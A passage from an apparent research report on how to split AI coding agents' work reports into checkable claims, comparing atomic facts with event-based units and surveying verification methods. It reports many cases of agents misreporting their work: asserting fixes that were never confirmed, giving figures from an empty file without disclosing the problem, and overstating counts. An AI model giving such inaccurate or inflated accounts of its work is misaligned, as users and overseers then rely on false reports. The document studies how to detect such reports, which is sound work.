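Automatic checks flagged this in 3.94% of the claims with the strict prompt and 13.42% with the looser one. When Gunjal and Durrett read the flagged cases, they found that many of the additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "in the US". They judged the added context excessive in 1.7% of the claims with the strict prompt and 9.6% with the looser one. At the higher rate, a biography with forty claims would have about four where the checker could put the error in the wrong place.

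Too little context did more harm in their second experiment. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and used the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic claims, 74.7% for molecular ones and 76.2% with the looser prompt. For claims that the evidence did not support, accuracy rose from 22.4% with bare claims to 38.8% with molecular ones, but the checker still passed most of them.

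### Checking a small claim beside its context

DnDScore keeps the small claim unchanged and gives the checker the context separately. The checker gets the source document, the small claim, and a fuller version that explains who or what the claim is about. It decides only whether the small claim is true.

In one example from the DnDScore paper, the small claim was "He began his wrestling career", about the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The model that added context gave Guerrera another wrestler's real name, so a checker that saw only the expanded claim rejected it. With DnDScore, the checker used the context but still accepted the small claim, which was true.

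Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze checked small claims from the FActScore biographies with and without their context. Factual precision was 35.92% without context and 51.60% with it. About 17% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from false to true (16.50% of all claims, against 0.48% the other way). The researchers attribute this to missing names. For example, a checker can't confirm "She has appeared in several television series" without context that identifies "she" as Susan Sarandon.

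That explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples rather than a comparison with human labels, so some of the new passes may be mistakes. For work reports, passing a false claim is usually the more worrying error, and this experiment gives little evidence that DnDScore catches more false claims.

DnDScore also doesn't solve the Tarantino problem. The checker has the 1930s context, but it still judges only whether he was a director, which is true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits a claim by who, what, when, where, why and how, finds evidence for each part, and then scores that evidence again against the full claim. This should work better here, because evidence that Tarantino directs films should score poorly against a sentence about 1930s cinema.

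The paper does not solve one kind of error, in which evidence supports a claim until a hidden fact undermines it. The skipped test in the invented report is an error of this kind.

### Newer work on what counts as one claim

*Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that there is no agreed definition of "atomic", and that both people and language models disagreed substantially about how many facts a text contains and how big each one is. Part of the difficulty is that a claim has to include its context to stand on its own, so it can't also be short.

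One response has been to check claims against a list of faults instead of just making them smaller. *CREDENCE* (2026) automates some of this by looking for claims that contain a second clause, claims with a pronoun where a name should be, and pairs of nearly identical claims. For example, it flags "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", a claim taken from a sentence about Einstein's work and his Nobel Prize, and replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name.

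These rules would help with repetition and missing names in a work report. The grammatical test is riskier, because it treats an adverbial clause as a sign that a claim needs splitting. Cutting "when the cache is off" from "The tests pass when the cache is off" leaves the much stronger claim that the tests pass.

Other guidelines now define the unit by its meaning. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), annotators mark a fact as incomplete if it lacks essential context, and as compound only if it contains several distinct claims even after allowing for that context. The model instructions in *PACE* (2026), which concerns hidden conflicts in users' requests, define an atomic fact as one indivisible piece of knowledge, not the shortest possible fragment, and require closely connected details of a single event to stay together.

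The best evidence that grouping related claims helps checkers comes from medicine. Iqbal and colleagues took 5,755 atomic claims from answers to medical questions, which physicians had already labelled true or false, and had annotators group them into 2,524 "snippets". A snippet might hold a diagnosis and the findings that support it, or a lab value and its normal range. The researchers scored checkers by F1 on false claims, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as a checker catches more false claims and wrongly flags fewer true ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.321 on the atomic claims and 0.431 on the snippets.

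Among the types of snippet that combine several claims, the biggest gain was for causes and conditions. This makes sense, because in "A because B" both A and B can be true while the "because" is false. The annotators also rewrote the snippets to stand alone, and this clearer wording explains some of the gain. When the researchers rewrote atomic claims in the same way without grouping them, they got only 26% of the gain for the combined types, so most of that gain came from the grouping.

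Grouping doesn't always help, though. All six checkers did better on snippets than on atomic claims when people had made the snippets, but four did worse when a model had made them. Iqbal and colleagues also keep some claims about the same subject separate when they don't add up to a single judgement, because merging them could hide one false claim among several true ones.

### Where the assumptions fail for reports of actions

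Rules made for biographies assume that facts are mostly separable. A biography can get Nash's graduation year wrong and still be right about his aptitude for mathematics. Statements in a work report often depend on a single action. Suppose an agent writes "I ran the migration, it updated 1,200 rows and it took 40 seconds", but never ran the migration. All three claims are false for the same reason, and a score based on the share of true claims would penalize the agent three times for one lie, but only once if it had left out the details.

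The Nash table has a milder version of this. In the hand-made split, four of the twelve claims concern the master's degree, so all four fail if he never earned it. A work report may consist almost entirely of such clusters, which are rare in biographies.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies splitting to claims about an agent's work. It requires each part of a claim to be necessary for the claim to be true, and all the parts together to be sufficient. This rule is useful because it forbids a split that turns "the failing tests" into "tests". But the paper also treats the parts as independent of one another once the trajectory is known.

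In its example, an agent fixes a loop that runs one step too many or too few, and the claim of success splits into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". Both parts depend on the same edit. If a checker gives each part an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that both are true is 64%. But if the only doubt is whether the edit is right, the chance could be as high as 80%.

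Claims in a work report also need a different kind of context. Gunjal and Durrett's method looks for one ambiguous name, usually the subject of the claim. In a work report the subject is nearly always "I", meaning the agent, and the ambiguity is in which tests it ran, on which version of the code and with what settings. Counting the documents that support a claim isn't much use either, because one test run after the final edit is better evidence that the code works than five runs before it.

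The other assumption is that facts don't change. Nash's degrees will always date from 1948, so a checker can look them up at any time and in any order. But "the tests pass" can be true at noon and false ten minutes later. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, runs the tests successfully, tidies the code and then reports, "I fixed the bug, tidied the code and the tests pass." A splitter would list three claims, and a checker could find a log entry to support each one, even though the tests never ran on the tidied code.

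R-ND partly addresses this, since its worked examples sometimes include the order of events as a separate claim. One such claim is that an actor's small roles came after his debut. The equivalent here would be "the tests passed after the agent tidied the code", and the log would show that no such run took place.

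## Events as the unit for reports of actions

When small claims mislead a checker, it is often because they no longer identify the action they describe. Work by philosophers and linguists on sentences about actions suggests using the event as the unit, which keeps the claims about one action together.

### Sentences about events

The traditional way to write "John cries" in logic treats crying as a property of John: Cry(john). In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a sentence with an action verb also refers to an event. Qian and Amblard (2011), in *Event in Compositional Dynamic Semantics*, write his version as

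∃e Cry(e, john)

which means that there is an event e, and e is a crying by John. Terence Parsons later made each participant a separate statement about the event, in what linguists call neo-Davidsonian semantics. In this version, "I fixed the failing tests" becomes

∃e [Fixing(e) ∧ Agent(e, I) ∧ Theme(e, the failing tests)]

The sign ∧ means "and", and the theme is the thing acted on. If the agent had also given the time and manner, as in "This morning I carefully fixed the failing tests", the formula would also contain Time(e, this morning) and Careful(e). Qian and Amblard list the most widely accepted roles, including agent, theme, instrument, location and time, but they note that nobody has settled how many roles there should be.

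One argument for this analysis is that it explains how modifiers behave. Qian and Amblard illustrate this with a sentence about John buttering toast slowly, deliberately, in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight. A speaker can reorder the modifiers or drop any of them, and if the full sentence is true, any shortened version is too. This follows from the formula, because removing a statement from a list joined by "and" can't make a true list false.

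A true sentence of this kind therefore never breaks into false pieces. (Negation is an exception: "I deleted no files on the production server" doesn't imply "I deleted no files".) But a false sentence can break into true pieces, and the formula shows how. "The migration ran cleanly on the production database" is

∃e [Migration(e) ∧ Clean(e) ∧ On(e, production)]

A splitter might turn this into two claims:

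∃e [Migration(e) ∧ Clean(e)]

∃e [Migration(e) ∧ On(e, production)]

Suppose the agent ran the migration cleanly on a test copy and then ran it on the production database, where it stopped halfway with an error. Both small claims are true, one of the test run and the other of the production run. The original sentence is false because no single run was both clean and on production. Splitting the sentence removed the requirement that both claims be about the same event.

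### Keeping the pieces of one event together

The analysis supports two opposite ways of splitting a report. A splitter can make each statement in the formula a separate claim, roughly as the R-ND rule from the previous section does, or it can keep all the statements about one event together. An event unit keeps them together but records a verdict on each statement, so the user can see which one failed.

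*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for checking long answers, uses a similar unit. It defines a claim as a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim with three parts: the founding, the year and the place. The claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part. *VERISCORE* contrasts this with SAFE, an earlier method based on FActScore's prompt, which split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place".

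Three raters compared claim lists from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. But they were choosing the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, so this doesn't directly test grouping by event. Annotators then checked 320 VeriScore claims against search results and found 135 inconclusive, partly because the results sometimes mentioned the parts of a claim without confirming that they belonged together. Splitting those claims into their parts would have hidden the lack of evidence for the connection between them.

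VeriScore returns only one verdict for the whole claim, supported or unsupported. An event unit also keeps the verdicts on the parts. For "I fixed the failing tests" in the invented report, the unit would hold:

- Act: the agent edited the code to fix the tests. Supported.
- Outcome: the tests now pass. Supported for eleven tests.
- Extent: this holds for all twelve. Contradicted, because the twelfth is skipped.

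"I updated the docs" is a second unit, and every part of it is supported. If a unit passes only when all its parts do, the report scores one out of two. If the agent had truthfully added "by editing the parser", the first unit would gain a part but the score would stay the same. If the report were split into atomic facts instead, the added phrase would count as another true claim and raise the score.

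| | Atomic facts | Event units |
|---|---|---|
| Content of one item | One property or relation | One reported action with its object, extent and outcome |
| Verdicts | One for each fact | One for each part and one for the unit |
| True detail added to a false claim | Usually raises the score | Leaves the score unchanged |
| Invented action described with three details | Several failures | One failure |
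| True pieces taken from different events | Can all pass | Fail, because the pieces must fit the same event |
| Main weakness | Connections between facts get lost | Event boundaries can be unclear |

### Verbs that include a result

"Fixed" and "edited" can describe the same work, but they commit the agent to different claims. *Decomposing and Recomposing Event Structure* (Gantt, Glass and White, 2021) explains the standard classification of such verbs, which goes back to the philosopher Zeno Vendler. One property it uses is telicity, or whether an event ends in a result, such as a change of state or location or the creation of something. "Jo ran to the park" describes an event with such a result, while "Jo ran around in the park" does not.

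In work reports, "fixed", "removed" and "deployed" normally imply a result. "I removed the old API calls" is false if any of the calls remain. "Worked on" and "looked into" imply no result. "Edited" implies that a file changed, but not that the change solved anything. A simple test is to add that the problem remains. "I edited the parser, but the tests still fail" makes sense, whereas "I fixed the failing tests, but they still fail" is a contradiction.

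The formula can show the result explicitly. If s is a state, the agent's claim to have fixed the tests becomes roughly

∃e ∃s [Editing(e) ∧ Agent(e, I) ∧ Result(e, s) ∧ Passing(s) ∧ Theme(s, the failing tests)]

The statements about e describe the act, and those about s describe the outcome. Result(e, s) is a further claim, that the act brought about the outcome. The agent may have edited the code and the tests may be passing, but if a colleague's commit had already repaired the tests, the agent did not fix them.

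The plural "tests" also raises the question of whether the claim applies to each test. Gantt and colleagues distinguish "The children smiled", where each child smiled, from "The committee met", where the members met as a group. "The tests pass" is like the first example because it is true only if each test passes.

Some results also happen all at once, while others happen bit by bit. A pull request is either merged or not, but an agent can migrate only six of eight modules, so the checker needs to count the migrated ones.

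A list of result verbs would help a splitter but would not be enough, because whether a verb implies an endpoint can depend on context. Gantt and colleagues point out that "I ran" has an endpoint if the listener knows that the speaker runs the same route every day, and may have none otherwise. Similarly, if the user asked for the full test suite, "I ran the tests" means that the whole suite ran to the end. If the user asked the agent to look into an unreliable test, it may mean only that the agent ran a few tests a few times.

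Most event descriptions don't include a result. In a large collection of English web text, annotators found a natural endpoint in only 20% of 29,984 event descriptions. The share is probably much higher in work reports, since agents write them to say what they have finished.

### Why the act and the outcome need separate verdicts

An agent can truthfully report that it made an edit or passed a limited check, then present that as proof of a further effect it hasn't established. Yang and colleagues call this error subtype "intermediate results as functional proof", and it covers 56 of the 339 claims they classified.

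In one of these sessions, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist when other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every block of database commands (SQL) that began with a comment, and all of them did. The calls were in the code, so a checker that looked only for the edit would have passed the claim.

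Case r5260 is harder, because the agent had also run a test. This is the plugin that started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client but hung in OpenCode, a coding tool, after the agent had assured the user that it would not. An event unit for the promised startup could record four findings:

- The agent rebuilt the plugin. Supported.
- It ran a standalone initialization test with a mock client. Supported.
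- The test completed in 19 milliseconds. Supported.
- The plugin starts normally in OpenCode. Unsupported when the agent wrote the report, and contradicted by the user's attempt.

Scoring these as four equal claims would give the report 75%, even though the one finding the user needed is false. If the checker keeps them together as one unit, the startup claim fails and the other three findings show how far the agent got.

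The agent hedged a little by writing "should" and asking the user to try again. Yang and colleagues still counted the claim as unfaithful, because the assurance at the end was stronger than a suggestion to try it. They propose a faithful version that gives the 19-millisecond result, mentions the mock client, and says that startup in OpenCode "remains to be checked" instead of making a claim about the outcome.

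The two verdicts also need different evidence. Evidence for an act usually comes from the trajectory, while evidence for an outcome has to come from the right version of the right object under the right conditions. In case r6761, the user wanted a card in the interface to show why something had failed. The agent edited a list on the Settings page instead and reported that the reason would appear in the card. A checker that verified the edit and then looked at the card would have found the problem.

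### Questions and answers about each event

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) presents QASemConsistency, a checking method built directly on neo-Davidsonian semantics. The method is meant to identify the exact part of a generated text that its source doesn't support.

A trained model writes question-and-answer pairs about each predicate in a sentence. A predicate is a verb or a noun for an action, such as "examination", and the model writes one pair for each of its arguments, meaning the people, things, times and places involved. "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile" produces three pairs for "bought", including "When did someone buy something? Yesterday", and four for "gave". Annotators then compare the pairs with the source. They first mark any answer that refers to something the source never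 mentions, and every pair with that answer automatically counts as unsupported. They then judge the remaining pairs, seeing all the pairs for one predicate together.

One example in the QASemConsistency paper is a news summary that said a man had died of measles. The source article reported that he had measles and had died, but that the cause of death was still unknown. FActScore's method produced the claim "The man died of measles", and marking that whole claim unsupported doesn't show which part lacks support. QASemConsistency separated "Who died? A man", which is supported, from "How someone died? From measles", which isn't. The whole summary scored 7 out of 12 with the question-and-answer pairs and 1 out of 5 with FActScore's claims.

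Cattan and colleagues collected judgements on 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and answers from AI search engines, with three annotators for each pair. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for the summaries, 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. An earlier project that had people highlight unsupported words in the same kind of news summaries had a kappa of 0.35. Asking smaller questions probably explains part of the difference, but Cattan and colleagues also trained their annotators and gave them regular feedback.

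For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs and not others. This is the best evidence here for recording verdicts on parts, because a single verdict on each of those events would have hidden either a true detail or a false one. The new annotators also found unsupported pairs in 10 of 74 summaries that the earlier annotators had marked as fully supported. On review, seven of the ten contained errors that the highlighting had missed, two were debatable and one was the new annotators' mistake.

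Language models were less reliable than people at judging the pairs. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported pairs, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 75.7% on the summaries, 82.4% on the biographies and 79.2% on the search answers. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained for fact-checking, scored only about three to five points lower.

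The question format seems to help. When the researchers turned the pairs into plain statements, the model Gemma 2 9B scored 3.3 to 6.3 points lower. They suggest that the checker uses words such as "where" and "who" to identify which part of the event to look at. But a small model rewrote the pairs, and any mistakes it made would also have lowered the scores.

QASemConsistency would need changes before it could check work reports. "I fixed the failing tests and updated the docs" would give about four pairs:

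- Who fixed something? I.
- What did someone fix? The failing tests.
- Who updated something? I.
- What did someone update? The docs.

Only the second pair is false, so the report would score 75%. Half the pairs are about who did the work, which in a work report is almost always the agent. The second pair also combines the act with the outcome, because the questions are based on the verb and "fixed" includes both. A splitter for work reports would have to drop the questions about who did the work and add one about the result, such as "What state are the tests in now?"

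### Fixed types of claim

Another way to get consistent units is to decide in advance what kinds of claim exist. Magomere and colleagues' splitting instructions list four kinds of checkable assertion: events, states, relations and attributions (who said what). They exclude pure conclusions and summaries. This exclusion is sensible for encyclopedic text, but a work report's main claim may be "Everything is in place", which a splitter could discard as a summary.

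Three systems that check AI agents have lists that are more specific to the task.

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, had language models play a game in which six characters move between rooms and do tasks, while one of them is secretly an impostor. The players meet to discuss where everyone was and vote on whom to eject. A language model sorts what they say into five types of claim:

- Location: a player was in a certain room or took a certain route.
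- Sighting: the speaker saw another player in a room.
- Activity: a player was doing a task, travelling or waiting.
- Accusation: the speaker suspects another player.
- Defence: the speaker vouches for another player.

Ordinary code then checks each claim against the game's log. Besides "true", "false" and "unverifiable", it can return "wrong room" when the claim has the right activity but the wrong place, and "near miss" when, for example, a player claims "I was there the whole time" but was there only briefly. These two verdicts show which part of the claim was wrong, as an event unit does. A checker needs a verdict similar to "near miss" when an agent reports updating eight modules but updated six.

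A person checked 200 randomly chosen claims and found that the system had extracted and judged 199 correctly. In a separate sample, the system found 220 of the 223 claims that a person had listed. These are excellent results, but the game makes the job unusually easy because the log records every player's position at every moment and there are only ten rooms. A coding agent's trajectory, by contrast, may not show whether the new version of a program is running.

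Even with the same five types, the number of claims depended partly on which model extracted them. From the same set of games, GPT-5.5 extracted 60.4 claims per game and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 71.6.

*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied typed claims to simulated robots that have to remember earlier events. One model writes short notes to a memory from the camera images, and another uses the notes to choose the next step. There are three types of claim. An event claim is a note proposed for the memory, a progress claim is that a step is complete, and a grounding claim gives an object's coordinates. Software compares each claim with the camera evidence, then admits, corrects or rejects it, or defers it until there is evidence.

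The progress claims most resemble the outcomes in a work report. In one run, the model wrote that the robot had pressed the first button. A pressed button disappears under the gripper, but this one was still visible in every image. The system deferred the claim, so the robot kept trying. The system admitted the claim once the button had disappeared. Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to report a step as complete at the point where such steps usually finish, whether or not the images showed that it had finished.

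Without the check that deferred these claims, success fell from 84.4% to 56.7% on one button task and from 35.6% to 13.1% on another. The average across all sixteen tasks fell much less, from 66.0% to 62.7%, because most tasks didn't depend on that check. Deferring would have suited case r5260, where the claim that the plugin starts in OpenCode could have waited until someone started it there. But deferring a claim works only if that claim is checked before the agent sends its report.

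Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use a completely fixed list. To detect agents that invent results, their system asks the same 15 yes-or-no questions about every run. They include whether a tool had an error, whether the agent read the file successfully, whether the file contained the requested information, and whether the agent told the user about any problem. A language model answers each question from only the relevant part of the trajectory. A logic program then combines the answers into five patterns of deception. The simplest is

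tool error ∧ substantive answer ∧ no problem disclosed

If any pattern matches, the system judges the agent deceptive. In one run, a user asked for inflation figures for the USA and China from a file. The agent opened the file, but the file's list of regions was empty. The agent gave figures anyway, without mentioning a problem. The file was on the right topic, so a checker that tested only whether the agent had read a relevant file would have passed the answer.

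Zhou and colleagues tested the system on runs from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering the questions. The system classified 89.6% to 96.9% of the runs correctly, depending on the agent. When asked directly for a verdict, the same model classified 60.8% to 71.3% correctly. But the test favoured the list of questions, because the researchers created the deceptive runs by breaking the tools or returning irrelevant files, which the questions cover.

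A fixed list helps most by letting checkers find omissions, because a question such as "Did the agent disclose any problem?" applies whether or not the agent mentioned one. It also makes reports easier to compare, since every run gets the same questions and an agent can't change how many there are by writing more.

The list of 15 questions misses anything that nobody thought to include. None of the questions covers whether tests pass or which version of a program is running, so the list would poorly suit most of the coding cases in this report. It could also make honest agents look deceptive. The instructions count any tool error, and coding agents routinely run commands that fail before they fix the problem. An agent that saw a failing test, repaired it and reported the repair could match the simplest pattern of deception if it didn't mention the earlier failure.

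### Objections to event units

The most obvious objection is that events have no clear boundaries. "I refactored the module" might refer to forty edits, which could count as one event or forty. Gantt and colleagues give the example of building a house, which a writer can describe in one clause or in a whole document about the foundation, the frame and the plumbing.

A checker can count events by following the agent's wording, without settling how many there really were. If an agent reports that it refactored a module, that is one unit. Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does, so the outcome to check is that the module behaves as it did before. If the agent also reports splitting the parser into two files as part of that work, the split belongs to the same unit.

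Splitters will still sometimes disagree under this rule. Gantt and colleagues had annotators compare 37,719 pairs of nearby event descriptions that overlapped in time. About 80% of the pairs described separate events and 6% described the same event, but in 13% one event was part of the other. Two splitters would be most likely to produce different numbers of units for those nested pairs.

Another objection is that some claims aren't about events. States are fairly easy to include, since Parsons gave them variables too, and VeriScore covers both events and states. "The service is healthy" needs an object, a version and a time, much as an action does.

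A statement that one event caused another needs its own claim, and evidence that rules out other causes. In case r4210, an agent investigating why an app played no sound told the user that a particular browser function produced a stream without any audio. An earlier assessment had only suggested this as a possibility, and none of the agent's tests isolated that function from the rest of the audio system. A checker using event units could confirm that there was no sound and that the code called the function, but not that the function caused the silence.

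General rules don't fit the event unit either. In case r3927, the agent said that a program doesn't print its completion message in a certain mode, and the user refuted this with a single run in that mode that printed the message. Causes and technical rules made up about an eighth of the claims that Yang and colleagues classified, so a splitter needs separate types for them, but events, their outcomes, and states probably cover most of the rest.

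Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, object to dividing sentences into a fixed set of roles because this can lose who said something, how certain they were, or what caused what, and because the parser makes mistakes. Their system records only which things in a sentence are connected, without naming the connection. It checks simple sentences whole and complicated ones one connection at a time, always giving the checker the full sentence.

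A report split into events can also keep the agent's original sentence next to the parts. If the agent wrote "the plugin should start normally", the checker would then see "should" even if the splitter had left it out. Parsing errors are still a problem. The parser that Cattan and colleagues trained scored only 75.9 out of 100 on verbs and 72.4 on nouns for actions, on a measure that counts both missed and wrong pairs. Current language models may do better, but a splitter that attaches a detail to the wrong event adds an error that the agent didn't make.

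The last objection is that grouping can hide detail, as coarse claims do. Recording a verdict on every part solves this, but only if the user or the training system receives those verdicts as well as the overall result. Event units then save less work than they seem to, because a unit with four parts still needs four judgements, although one search of the trajectory will often find the evidence for all of them.

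## Splitting a report step by step

The procedure below splits a work report into event units. It combines rules from several methods, most of them designed for other kinds of text, such as financial research and search summaries.

1. Drop plans and opinions.
2. Find each action the agent reports and start a unit for it.
3. Within the unit, separate the act from its outcome.
4. Record the extent the agent claimed, such as "all eight modules".
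5. Give each stated cause a claim of its own.
6. Merge statements that repeat one another.
7. Stop. Split further only if the parts could get different verdicts and the difference would matter to the reader.

The person or model splitting the report should work from the report and the user's request, without seeing the trajectory. A splitter that has seen an error may split the related part of the report more finely, and the number of claims would then depend on what went wrong instead of on what the agent wrote.

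### Dropping plans and opinions

Many methods start by removing statements that can't be checked. Song and colleagues ignore advice and subjective opinions. The prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, also excludes speculation and promotion. If a sentence mixes general remarks with one specific fact, the model keeps only the fact. It would reduce "The parser is much cleaner now and no longer reads the config file twice" to "The parser no longer reads the config file twice."

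Some of these rules would work badly for work reports if copied unchanged. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real financial requests, excludes "process narration" along with forecasts and recommendations. That makes sense for an answer about a company's earnings, where nobody needs to check "I then looked at the cash flow statement". But a work report consists largely of process narration, and the same rule would discard "I ran the full test suite".

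Vague sentences are another difficulty. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that drops a sentence if its readers probably couldn't agree on what it means. This avoids blaming a writer for something they didn't say, but it could also discard "Everything is in place". A splitter for work reports should therefore keep such a sentence in the agent's words and interpret it using the request.

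Plans are usually easy to recognize. A splitter can drop "Next I'll update the changelog." It should keep "The plugin should start normally now," which is worded as a forecast but assures the user about work the agent has already done. Models sometimes mistake descriptions of finished work for plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, had a model extract plans from coding agents' messages, then checked 50 passages by hand. They found that 33 of the 171 extracted plans were not stated in the text, and some of those came from descriptions of a fix. A splitter that made the same mistake while removing plans would discard real claims.

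### One unit for each action

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also split real work reports, which makes their study the closest precedent for the next steps. They took the final message from 5,450 coding sessions and had a model list what each agent said it had done, had not done or had achieved. The model found 20,641 claims, about 3.8 per report, including 12,831 actions, 6,561 outcomes and 1,075 statements that the agent had not done something.

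Statements about what an agent didn't do are easy to overlook. "I did not change the config" gets its own unit, because the user may rely on it and skip reviewing the config. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted such a claim as supported if no recorded action touched the thing it named.

They listed actions and outcomes as separate claims, whereas an event unit keeps an action and its outcome together, with a verdict on each. The splitter often has to find both in a single verb. "I removed the old parser" reports an action (the agent deleted parser code) and an outcome (the program no longer contains the old parser). Sometimes the outcome comes in a later sentence, such as "The build works again", and the splitter should attach it to the action that supposedly produced it. If the report doesn't mention such an action, the outcome becomes a unit about a state.

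The splitter then records how much the claim covers, as shown by numbers or by words such as "all", "every" and "full". If the agent didn't state this, the splitter can usually take it from the request. The splitter records only what the agent claimed and leaves the checker to find the true number.

Each part should also keep the agent's qualifications and point back to the words it came from. The prompt in *AgenticFinBench* requires both, and the pointer has to mark the shortest stretch of the answer that states the claim. If a part fails its check, the pointer shows the user which words were wrong.

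### Causes and restatements

Suppose an agent writes, "The tests were failing because the cache was stale, so I cleared it." Clearing the cache is an action, and the log can show whether it happened. The claim about the cause needs different evidence, such as the same tests failing again after someone restores the stale cache. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, gives causal claims their own type for this reason, and uses each claim's type to determine which kind of evidence to treat as authoritative.

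The causal claim should keep both the cause and the effect, as in "the stale cache made the tests fail". Only causes that the agent states need a separate claim. "Fixed" also implies that an edit caused a result, but that connection can stay inside the unit, because otherwise nearly every verb that includes a result would produce an extra claim.

A report may give the same result in its first line, in a list and at the end. *Core* (2024), a method for filtering claims before scoring them, counts only informative, unique claims, so repeated or trivial ones can't raise the score.

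Yang and colleagues merged repeated statements in work reports only if the statements made the same assertion about the same state, and kept a link to every place the assertion appeared. If an agent writes "the tests pass" before its last edit and again afterwards, the two statements concern different versions of the code and need separate verdicts.

Looking for duplicate claims within each sentence won't find many restatements. When Metropolitansky and Larson did this, they removed only 452 of 73,681 claims. A work report is more likely to repeat a claim in another paragraph and in different words.

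### When to stop

*AgenticFinBench* already contains something close to the first of the stopping rule's two conditions. Its prompt tells the model to split a conjunction whenever evidence could support or reject one part independently of the other. This is a good reason to separate "I fixed the failing tests" from "I updated the docs".

On its own, though, this condition would allow much too much splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson show why with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It splits into one claim for each state, and the California claim splits again into the claims that some state has such a ban, that California has a ban of some kind, and that California exists. Each of these could be true even if California had never banned plastic bags, so each could get a different verdict from the claim it came from. They conclude that the search for atomic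 claims has no clear endpoint, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

The second condition determines when to stop splitting. Someone reading about a bag ban in California doesn't need a verdict on whether California exists, and a user who reads "I fixed the failing tests" doesn't need one on whether the project has tests.

Metropolitansky and Larson offer a precedent for judging claims by their effect on the result. They treat missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim omits the podcast, a checker might find that he opposed regulations in health care and reject a true claim. To test for this, they write the fullest version of a claim, gather evidence separately for the short and full versions, and compare the verdicts.

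Someone designing a splitter could test a proposed split in a similar way, by checking a sample of reports with and without it. If the parts nearly always got the same verdict as the whole, they could drop the split.

That test can't show whether a difference matters to the reader. Yang and colleagues suggest that the depth of checking should follow the decision the report supports. In one report they examined, an agent made a counting error, but its comparison of two directories was still usable. In case r4055, an agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. A reader who believed the agent could have thought the merged code contained the fix. "The agent pushed the fix" and "the pull request contains the fix" therefore need separate verdicts.

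A splitter has to guess what the reader cares about, but the request is usually a good guide. If in doubt, the splitter should include a part, because a missing part can hide an error and an unnecessary one only adds one judgement. The part should go inside an existing unit so that the number of units doesn't change.

This creates a problem for strict units, which fail if any part fails. If an agent reports that the tests passed in 40 seconds and they took 45, few users would want the whole unit marked false. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate apps and websites, labels each task requirement as hard or soft. A hard requirement must hold for the task to succeed, and a soft one is an additional check. The same labels would work for the parts of a unit. The running time would be a soft part, so the checker would report the error without failing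 the unit.

Report n444 in the study by Yang and colleagues is a difficult test of the rule. The agent said it had built a list of entities with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. In fact the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the simpler baseline found no clear error. A fine split gives three parts:

- The page has a list of entities.
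- The list can load more entries.
- It loads them automatically as the user scrolls.

The first two parts are true and the third is false, so the rule's first condition is met. Whether the second condition is met depends on the request. If the user asked for infinite scroll, the third part is hard and the unit fails. If the user wanted any way to see all the entities, the button is enough, and a soft part would record the difference. When the request doesn't make clear which the user wanted, the safer default is to make the part hard, because "infinite scroll" has a definite meaning and a user who reads it will expect that behaviour. Two careful splitters could still disagree about this case even if both follow the rule.

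### Claims about sets

A claim about a set can become one claim with a recorded count or a separate claim for each member. Case r7024, the tooltip session from Yang and colleagues, shows the difference: the agent reported "7 locations updated" but had missed one, a button on a chart. With a recorded count, the result is one false unit:

"Tooltip added in seven locations. Found in six. Missing from the chart button."

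If each location gets its own claim, six of the seven claims are true. Both versions identify the button and keep the six real additions, but splitting by location gives the tooltip seven times the weight of any other action in the report.

Whichever version the splitter uses, it has to specify what counts as done at each location. The agent had imported the tooltip component for the chart button but hadn't used it there, so a search for the component's name would have found it in all seven places. The claim to check is that the tooltip appears on the button.

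Some claims about a set can't be split into claims about its members. In case r4162, the miscounted to-do list, the agent reported fourteen pending items when there were ten. Splitting the count by item would give ten true claims and four about unnamed files that don't exist. The total describes the whole list, so it should stay as one claim with both numbers recorded. The statement that four new files were created is a separate claim, and it is true.

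The wrong total was also in a file that recorded the project's state, and the agent had to correct it there when the user asked how the list had grown from six to fourteen. A later agent could have read the file and relied on the wrong total.

A recorded count works well when the agent says the same thing about every member, as in "I renamed the option in all eight modules". Separate claims are better when the agent says something different about each member. *CLAIR-Fin* splits a comparison of four countries into four claims, one for each country. "I set the timeout to 30 seconds in the API and 60 in the worker" should become two claims, because each has a different value to check.

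The checker should name the exceptions as well as count them, because a count alone gives every item equal weight. Seven out of eight modules may sound nearly finished, but the missing one could handle payments.

### A worked example

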